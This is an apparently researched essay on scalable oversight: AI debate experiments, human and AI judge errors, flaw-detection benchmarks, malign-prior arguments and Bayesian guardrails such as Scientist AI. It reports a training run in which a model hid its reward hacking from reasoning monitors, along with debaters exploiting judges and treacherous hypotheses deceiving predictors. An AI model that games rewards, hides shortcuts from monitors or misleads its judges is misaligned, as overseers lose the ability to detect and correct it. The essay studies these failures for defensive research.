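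People who hold this view expect the problem to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots. They can also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Most importantly, training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A reviewer who finds few errors in an agent's papers may therefore learn little about how many they contain.

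One of their suggestions is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and to score these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then check the new studies carefully and would have fewer links to consider, but the new studies could still rest on an assumption behind all the original research.

### A fixed function and a judge under pressure

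Because a hash function is fixed in advance, attackers have time to prepare, but cryptographers can also spend years looking for defects before anyone relies on it. They can easily recognize a defect, since anyone can confirm a collision in moments by hashing the two inputs. Engineers can then plan to replace the function.

When a debater wins by misleading the judge, training makes it more likely to do so again, even if nobody intends this. The developer sees only that the debater won, which would also happen if the debater had been right. Even if someone discovers the judge's error, the developer can't replace human judgement with a newer version, although better instructions or more expert judges may help.

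An AI model that imitates people's verdicts is more like a hash function than a human judge is, since it doesn't get tired and its developers can keep it fixed. But debaters can play millions of games in front of it and learn to exploit both its mistakes in imitating people and the mistakes it copied from them.

Developers have an advantage over the designers of a hash function because they control the attacker during training. They decide how long to train the debaters and can record every question that reaches the judge. If debates start to converge on a strange type of question, developers can stop training and give a sample of those questions to people with more time and expertise. This will expose the judge's errors only on questions that those people judge more accurately.

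## What experiments show about real judges

To find a flaw in a human judge, researchers have to ask people questions with known answers and see which ones they get wrong. The researchers then have to rule out other explanations for the errors, such as weak debaters, a protocol that kept the evidence from the judge, or a mistake in the answer key. Recent experiments are larger and more careful, but they rarely rule out all of these explanations.

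### Reading a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the debaters had no such extra information, AI judges often did no better after a debate than when they answered directly.

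Their study, published in October 2026, tests whether a debate can correct a belief the judge already holds. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic flight proved unworkable.

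Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three rounds of up to 100 words. The debater arguing for the false statement also had to defend a false general view, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In one debate it argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist.

The human judges were not experts in these subjects. Each first chose between the true and the false general view, and Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half started with the false one. The judge then picked one of the two specific statements, read a single debate about them, and picked again.

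In the basic experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Random switching doesn't explain this well, because 35% of those who began with the wrong answer changed it, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one. The gain is statistically significant even after correcting for the study's many tests (p = 0.028).

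The true effect is probably smaller than 16 percentage points. In two other experiments, people also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% among 127 people in one experiment and from 50% to 54% among 105 people in the other. Neither gain was significant after the correction. Across all three experiments, 157 of 324 people were right before the debate and 190 were right afterwards, a gain of about 10 points. This is still good evidence that debate helps, since 58 people switched to the right answer and only 25 switched to the wrong one.

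### Whether the correction spreads

Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a different question on the same topic. Someone who read about American policy in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected a general belief that supersonic aircraft never existed, this person should do better on both questions.

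Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% on the new question afterwards. Carro and colleagues' own test does not support their claim that the benefit of debate transfers. They compared 58.43% with the 50% expected from guessing, and the corrected p-value was 1.0. The plausible range for the true figure is 49% to 67%, so there may be no benefit.

They also point out that 58.43% is very close to the result of the basic experiment. But with so few people, the true difference between the two could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. Nor does a p-value of 1.0 show that the benefit fails to transfer, because the experiment was too small to tell.

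An engineer who replaces a weak hash function removes the weakness from every message at once. But if a debate corrects only the answer under discussion, the judge still holds the mistaken belief, and the developer needs another debate for every question that belief affects.

### Tracing the remaining mistakes

In one of the study's experiments, eighty people questioned a single copy of the same AI model, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not it was true. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. Accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The protocol's lack of an opponent is the most likely explanation for this failure, because the judges came from the same pool as in the debates. But the comparison is imperfect, because these judges started with higher accuracy than those in the basic debate experiment.

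The mistakes people made after a full debate are harder to explain. In the basic experiment, 39 of the 92 judges still chose the false statement. They may have overlooked a decisive argument, or the truthful debater may never have made one. Carro and colleagues did not measure how often the debaters knew the right answer, and no expert checked the statements. One general view they counted as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ, so some judges they classed as mistaken may have had good reason for their choice.

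The debaters argued for assigned statements and nobody had trained them to win, so the study measures how people judge fairly ordinary debates. It does not estimate ε, the judge's error rate, on the induced distribution that trained debaters would produce. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results are about average cases, not worst cases.

### AI models as judges

In most training the judge would be an AI model, and Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models. The judges read the same transcripts, so differences between their results must come from the judges.

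Those differences were large. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although this drop was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others changed little. The paper's title, which says weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, is therefore a little too broad.

Models usually knew the facts already, so a debate had little to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed some of them to hold the false general view. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instruction told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and models may differ in which part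 they follow.

If a developer tests debate with human judges and then trains with an AI judge, the test results do not carry over, because the judge was the component being tested. Results from one AI model may not carry over to the next either. Other research from 2026, which Carro and colleagues review, found that debaters can learn during training to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses.

Before any debate, AI judges without an assigned belief were right about 80% of the time on average, far more often than people who had read a debate, so someone who wanted only the right answers would have done better to ask one of the weaker models. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody can trust the model's answer, but in practice judges will often have good reason to think the model knows more than they do.

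### When people defer to the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied that situation in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). They began with an influential 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model while answering difficult questions. These people did better than the model alone or people without it, and Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

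Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts. On one of the two sets of questions, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people sent the model fewer messages when they answered correctly (4.5 on average) than when they answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests that people followed a simpler strategy of answering by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model.

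Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right on any group of them. If the person answers those 40 and copies the model's answers to the rest, they will get about 82 right. This beats the model's 70, even though the person has not examined any of the model's arguments. If a later model also knows the 40 answers, the person adds nothing.

The transcripts can't prove that people did this, because hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. Conversation length made no difference on the other set of questions, which were about stories too long to read in the time allowed. That fits the explanation, since few people would have known those answers without help.

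Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the preliminary one, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from an early ChatGPT model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69%. People who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

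In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an artificial language.

1. The participant estimated how likely each of the two answers was to be right.
2. The participant read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were right most of the time but not always, and gave a new estimate. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check.
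3. The participant spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

People with the suggestions got 73% right and people without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). GPT-4 got 36 of the 48 questions right (75%), so a participant who always copied it would have scored slightly higher than the average participant in either group did after about 16 hours of research.

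People's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose again after the online research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant, who had found nothing to contradict a wrong answer, wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what a person already believes.

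A reasonable person could behave much the same way, though. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up no evidence against 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Someone who finds nothing should then raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to 78%, even when GPT-4 is wrong. To separate bias from weak research, the experiment would have needed a group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. People did raise their confidence less when GPT-4 was wrong, so the research gave them some information.

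Part of the failure can be traced to the help the judges received. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts considered only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The judges also had too little time and knowledge, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much each problem contributed. Recchia and colleagues say their results apply to these simple protocols and reveal little about stronger ones, such as debates with several rounds.

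There is a good case for comparing oversight protocols with a tougher baseline, in which the judge simply trusts the answer the model thinks is right. In many debate experiments, including the one with 507 people, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes everything the consultant says scores 50%, which is easy to beat. Trusting the model's own best answer does much better. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight protocol had beaten this baseline with a leading model.

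### Naming the mistake

All these experiments score only the judge's final choice, so a judge who rejects a faulty argument for a bad reason gets the same mark as one who finds the fault. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which the mistakes are known and mostly labelled by experts. The collections are meant for research on helping judges, but the paper tests only AI models working alone.

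Detecting a mistake and saying what it is turned out to be different skills. On graduate-level science questions, three models were about equally good at telling sound solutions from faulty ones, but GPT-4o was clearly worse than the other two at saying what was wrong.

The programming questions show that it can be hard to name a flaw. Each includes a program and an argument about whether it works. The best model almost always recognised whether the argument's verdict was right, but it explained what was wrong with a faulty argument only 77% of the time. Human programmers did so 60% of the time. When the verdict was right but the reasons for it were wrong, the figures fell to 40% for the best model and 26% for the programmers.

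These scores measure agreement with another expert's description of the flaw. The low human scores suggest that experts often describe the same faulty argument differently, whereas cryptanalysts do not disagree in this way about whether two inputs collide. Another AI model judged whether two descriptions matched, so its errors also affect the scores.

Labelled mistakes could still help researchers find out why debate fails. If debate becomes less accurate on harder questions, the judge may be struggling, or the debaters may have found that misleading arguments work. Win rates look the same in both cases. With a labelled solution, researchers can check whether the debater who attacked it pointed to the real flaw, and whether that point or something else persuaded the judge.

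### Attempts at repair

UK AISI has a research programme on these problems. AISI's *Cognitive Science* treats human error in supervision as something to design around. It asks whether training signals improve when developers give more weight to confident judges, pool several people's answers, or let judges talk to each other first. The October 2026 study tested all three methods.

People who had read a debate were right more often when they were confident. Overall, 61.3% of their answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But a developer who kept only those confident answers would discard almost three quarters of the judgements, and the discarded questions might be the ones on which the AI system most needs correction.

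Carro and colleagues tested voting by combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups after the debate, and in 65.28% when more confident people's answers counted for more. If each person is right 59% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the observed results. With only 72 groups, the results could also fit a fair amount of shared error. They did not look for questions on which most people have the same misconception, where voting makes accuracy worse.

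Discussion in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 62.2% of the time afterwards, compared with 63% before, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In panels made up of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. A panel of seven copies was no better than a panel of three. Discussion did improve panels of seven mixed models, from 58% to 64%, but Carro and colleagues had also given those judges different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

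Several of AISI's other questions remain open. It wants researchers to run prover–estimator debate with human participants and to test whether small changes in the judge's answers produce large changes in the result. It also asks whether cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced to stop debaters from exploiting vague language, works in new experiments with people. Cross-examination is difficult to arrange with people because nobody can question a saved copy of a human debater.

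The programme assumes that every output has a quality that someone could in principle know. Experiments need this assumption because researchers can count mistakes only when they know the answers. But developers want to use debate mostly on questions that nobody can answer yet, and a fix that works on facts about Concorde may not work on those questions.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Repairing an overseer's training signal can also leave the overseer less informed. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

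Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half while it was actually growing. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training, the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

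The cause is clearer here than in any of the experiments with judges. In a similar run, Google hid the written reasoning so that the penalty could not depend on it, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The fault was therefore in the training setup. A more perceptive overseer in the same position might have made things worse, because it would have penalised more of the model's mentions of shortcuts.

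It resembles the flaw in the Linea code, where the hash function was sound but the program left two values out of the hash. Google's remedy is similar too, since it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, and Google inferred the rise in shortcuts from features of the solutions, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Google could make the comparison only because it had a second way to detect shortcuts, one that did not depend on the model mentioning them.

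## Arguments that assume an ideal predictor

Debate proofs assume an ideal human judge, and much of the worry is about real judges. Other alignment arguments assume an ideal predictor, which draws exactly the right conclusions from its data. Researchers also disagree about whether even an ideal predictor would be safe.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff described the best-known ideal predictor in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the data were produced. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far. The probability it assigns to a digit coming next is the share of the remaining weight on programs that output that digit next.

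Suppose the data are a hundred digits that alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. A 30-bit program that alternates forever fits them, and so does a 50-bit program that alternates for a hundred digits and then prints only ones. The shorter program has about a million times the weight (2^20), so the predictor gives 0 a much higher probability than 1 as the next digit.

If a program L bits long generates the data, the predictor makes at most L mistakes, however long the data continue. A mistake here means giving the wrong digit at least as much weight as the right one, so each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, because no program is the beginning of another, and it never falls below the true program's weight of 2^-L. For random data, the hypotheses are programs that output probabilities. The squared gaps between the predicted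 and true probabilities of the next digit then add up, on average, to at most about 0.35L.

No computer can run this predictor, because that would require identifying which programs will never print another digit, and no general method can do this. Real predictors can only approximate it.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of the simple programs could steer this predictor. The argument has four steps.

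1. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules that can produce very rich patterns.
2. Intelligent beings could evolve in such a universe and work out that people elsewhere use Solomonoff's predictor to make important decisions.
3. The beings could take control of a part of their universe that some short program reads out as its output, and write there the same data that those people's predictor has seen.
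4. That program then fits the data perfectly and keeps its weight. When an important decision comes up, the beings write whatever will lead people to the choice they want.

This matters only if such programs outweigh the honest one, which has to specify the laws of our universe and the location of the predictor's camera. Suppose the laws of either universe take 400 bits and the camera's location takes 600. The beings can write in a place that takes only 200 bits to specify, and they can work out by reasoning which cameras matter. Dividing their effort among 2^100 candidate cameras adds the equivalent of 100 bits. Their total is 700 bits, compared with 1,000 for the honest program, which gives them 2^300 times the weight. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones, and with others the honest program would have more weight.

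The bound on mistakes doesn't rule out such an attack. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows up to 1,000 mistakes, and a wrong answer about a missile launch counts the same as a wrong digit in a weather record. The attackers' program loses its weight after one false prediction, but people may already have acted on that prediction. If Christiano is right, the ideal predictor itself fails, and a better approximation could be more dangerous than a crude one. With hash functions, by contrast, the usual worry is that the real function fails where a random oracle would be safe.

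*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings live inside programs, so they cannot run Solomonoff's predictor or simulate anyone who does. This is true, but people cannot run the predictor either, so the malign prior argument has to be about approximations. The beings may need only a good guess about which data matter, but it is unclear how much weight a cruder predictor would give them.

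Another reply is that the predictor is reasoning well. If the evidence suggests that it is in a simulation whose owners may interfere, people should believe this too, and there is no attack. Wyeth held this view but partly gave it up in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Christiano answered a similar point by saying that the formula people write down would have to match what they would believe on reflection, and that attackers could exploit any mismatch. This seems right, since the weights depend on the choice of programming language, and nobody chooses a language to express their views about simulations.

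An honest hypothesis can also give an attacker influence. In a comment under Demski's *Formal inner alignment prospectus* (2021), John Wentworth imagines asking a predictor what will be done by Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate whoever is asking. Dr Nefarious controls the answer if the prediction is correct, and an incorrect prediction would mean the predictor had failed.

### Asking when hypotheses disagree

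In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a predictor that learns to imitate a person, called the demonstrator, and acts only to the extent that its leading hypotheses agree.

1. The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, each with a weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. A hypothesis counts as leading if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones.
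3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one leading hypothesis assigns a 70% probability to the demonstrator turning left and 30% to turning right, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator then turns left 60% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks the other 10%. If one hypothesis assigns 100% to a driver braking and another assigns 100% to the driver accelerating, the imitator always asks.

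If the true hypothesis is among the leaders, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking the demonstrator adds a little to an action's total probability, because the demonstrator may choose the same action. With a 1% chance of asking, no action is more than 1.01 times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator made every choice. Over 100 such steps, no sequence of events is more than about 2.7 times as likely, provided that the world reacts the same way regardless of who chose the action.

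Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true hypothesis stays among the leaders at every step, where w is its starting weight. They also proved that questions become rare, in the sense that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, has an expected total of at most A(24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of possible actions. A further theorem limits the chance of a bad event that the demonstrator would almost never cause.

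They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's choices. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which needed a recommendation, the imitator asked an average of 487 times. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The bounds are far weaker than this result. With α = 10^-14, as in the simulation, and equal starting weights, the chance of ever losing the true hypothesis is at most about one in 190 million. But the limit on questions is about 2 × 10^50, so it doesn't restrict a run of 32,768 steps. The theorem about bad events gives a limit below 100% only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event has more than 20 billion billion zeros after the decimal point.

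The theorems also require the true hypothesis to be on the list and α to be smaller than that hypothesis's weight. Cohen and colleagues concede that the first condition is often unrealistic, and nobody knows the weight for a real person.

### How many questions treachery costs

The method was meant to limit the damage from treacherous hypotheses, which predict well until a false prediction would serve some goal of their own. Cohen presented it in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the comments, Christiano asked how many questions the method would require.

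Suppose there are a million equally weighted hypotheses and a million decisions. On one decision, not known in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same disastrous action and only the true one disagrees. On every other decision, a single false hypothesis disagrees and the rest are right. The imitator cannot tell whether the hypothesis that disagrees is the true one, so it has to query about a million times. A predictor that followed the weighted majority would make at most 19 mistakes, but one of them could be the disastrous action. Christiano thought that the true hypothesis about a real person might have a weight w below 2^(−10^14), in which case a method whose number of queries is proportional to 1/w would be hopeless.

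Cohen agreed that the worst case was at least this bad but called it preposterous in practice. Most wrong hypotheses about a person fail on ordinary observations, so each early question would remove a large share of them. The number of later questions would then depend on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the true one's. Christiano replied that this ratio could be enormous. If hypotheses are a trillion bits long, a treacherous one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the true one, which would give it about 10^30 times the weight.

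Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be shorter than a treacherous one, because a treacherous one must compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. Christiano disagreed, arguing that a short program can generate a longer one, so a program that derives the demonstrator's behaviour by reasoning might be shorter than a direct description of it. He added that if Cohen were right, developers could just use the shortest hypothesis that fits. Cohen accepted this and said the work was for the case where his expectation is wrong.

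Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, then sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. It assumes that treacherous hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. The imitator takes the action with more weight behind it if the lead exceeds ε, since treacherous hypotheses alone could not produce that lead, or if all the hypotheses agree. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator. This takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. If ε is 1/1,000 and δ is 1/100,000, that is about 110 questions instead of up to 100,000.

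Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for such demonstrators, but thought ε/δ could well be 2^100 or more. A real system might also have to run far more hypotheses at once, and waiting for an answer may not be safe.

The exchange reduced a vague worry about hidden goals to a single ratio, though nobody can measure that ratio for hypotheses about a real person. Another commenter thought most of the danger comes instead from the ways ordinary neural network training differs from exact updating of weights.

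### A bound on harm

The same leading hypotheses can be used to block an AI agent's dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The others could outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct one.

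Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1% under the first, 2% under the second and 60% under the third. The weighted average is about 0.9%, so a guardrail that blocks actions when this average is above 5% would allow this one. If the guardrail uses the highest estimate among the leading theories instead, the result depends on α. With α = 0.5%, all three theories are leading, so the highest estimate is 60% and the guardrail blocks the action. With α = 5%, the third theory's weight is too low for it to be leading, so the highest estimate is 2% and the guardrail allows the action.

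Misleading data can reduce the weight of the true theory, but data from the true source favour it on average, so the chance that its weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. If α is less than δ times that starting value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays among the leading theories, and the highest of their risk estimates is never lower than the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 1%, α has to be below about 0.0000098.

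The team tested this on a simulated game with ten actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average. Even a guardrail that used the true theory gave little protection with a risk threshold of 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk cause an explosion 93% of the time.

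The data may also fail to distinguish harm from recorded harm. A theory about what really happens and a theory about what the records will show make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records. After that, the data favour the theory about the records. But until then both can remain among the leading theories, so if tampering is harm under the true theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

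### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio's team proposed a larger system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals. *Beyond AGI*, a summary from the United Nations University, gives the example of a medical AI that recommends a risky treatment to meet a quota. Scientist AI would detect the conflict with the clinical evidence and block the recommendation. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and aim to increase only intelligence.

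The July 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues relies on two rules for training. The data must separate facts from claims, so a website's statement that the Earth is flat becomes "this website said that the Earth is flat". Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. The predictor may learn that announcing a bank failure would cause one, but training doesn't reward it for causing the failure.

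The theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that would still be dangerous behind the guardrail. It groups all possible predictors by training loss, a score for how far each one is from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. The chance is then at most C × R. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion.

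The proof is short, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^-20000. But the errors might have a common cause. If 1% of predictors share a misconception that produces all 10,000 errors, the share that makes them all is 1%. Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

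Bengio and colleagues also discuss hypotheses about malicious agents. They argue that a predictor can model such agents without becoming one, that its explanations would reveal them, and that it would predict the harm they cause, so the guardrail would block it. This argument works for a saboteur in our world, but it is less convincing against the beings in Christiano's argument, whose program could describe a world in which the harm never happens. Bengio and colleagues also suggest starting beliefs that favour short descriptions, as Solomonoff's do. They expect dangerous mechanisms to make up only a small part of those beliefs, which Christiano's argument challenges.

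Even the exact posterior might not be safe enough over a long period. Suppose each prediction that the guardrail allows multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.1. If these effects accumulate, 100 predictions multiply the odds by almost 14,000, which raises odds of one in a million to more than 1%. The developer therefore has to show separately that the total is acceptable. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

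### What remains, and what can be tested

| Remaining problem | Imitator that asks | Harm bound of 2024 | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true hypothesis is missing | The theorems do not apply | The highest estimate may be too low | The accuracy argument assumes that some available causal model is correct |
| Computation is limited | It may be impossible to find all the leading hypotheses | An agent may find gaps in the approximate estimates | The network may differ from the posterior, and the theorem limits only dangerous patterns of error |
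| Predictions change what they predict | The theorem on bad events needs the world to ignore who chose the action | The true theory must include the effects of the guardrail | The predictor estimates the effect of publishing each possible answer |

A developer can test a real predictor for errors due to limited computation. On small problems, such as the game with 1,024 theories, the developer can calculate the exact posterior and compare the network's answers with it. On larger problems, the developer can rephrase a question to see whether the answer changes, and check whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. These tests find ordinary errors, but an agent trying to get an action approved may search for the rare questions on which the predictor fails.

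Testing whether the true hypothesis is missing is harder. If the predictor's 90% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, the true hypothesis may be missing, or the approximation may be poor. Good forecasts don't show that the true hypothesis is included, since a false one may agree with it on everything tested so far. Researchers could at least rerun the simulated game without the true hypothesis and see how often the bound fails.

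Publishing a prediction can affect the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, but a 90% chance if it is 90%, because depositors panic. Either forecast would be accurate if published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to ordinary program code with written rules, which can select the safer one. Developers can also test some effects of predictions on harmless events by publishing forecasts in some randomly chosen cases, withholding them in others, and checking whether the predictor correctly forecast the difference, but nobody can run this experiment with bank failures or more harmful events.

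Bengio and colleagues suggest checking the theorem's R by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Accuracy tests also cannot expose a treacherous hypothesis until its predictions start to go wrong. Developers could read samples of the predictor's explanations for signs of hidden agents, but this would reveal only reasoning stated in the explanations.
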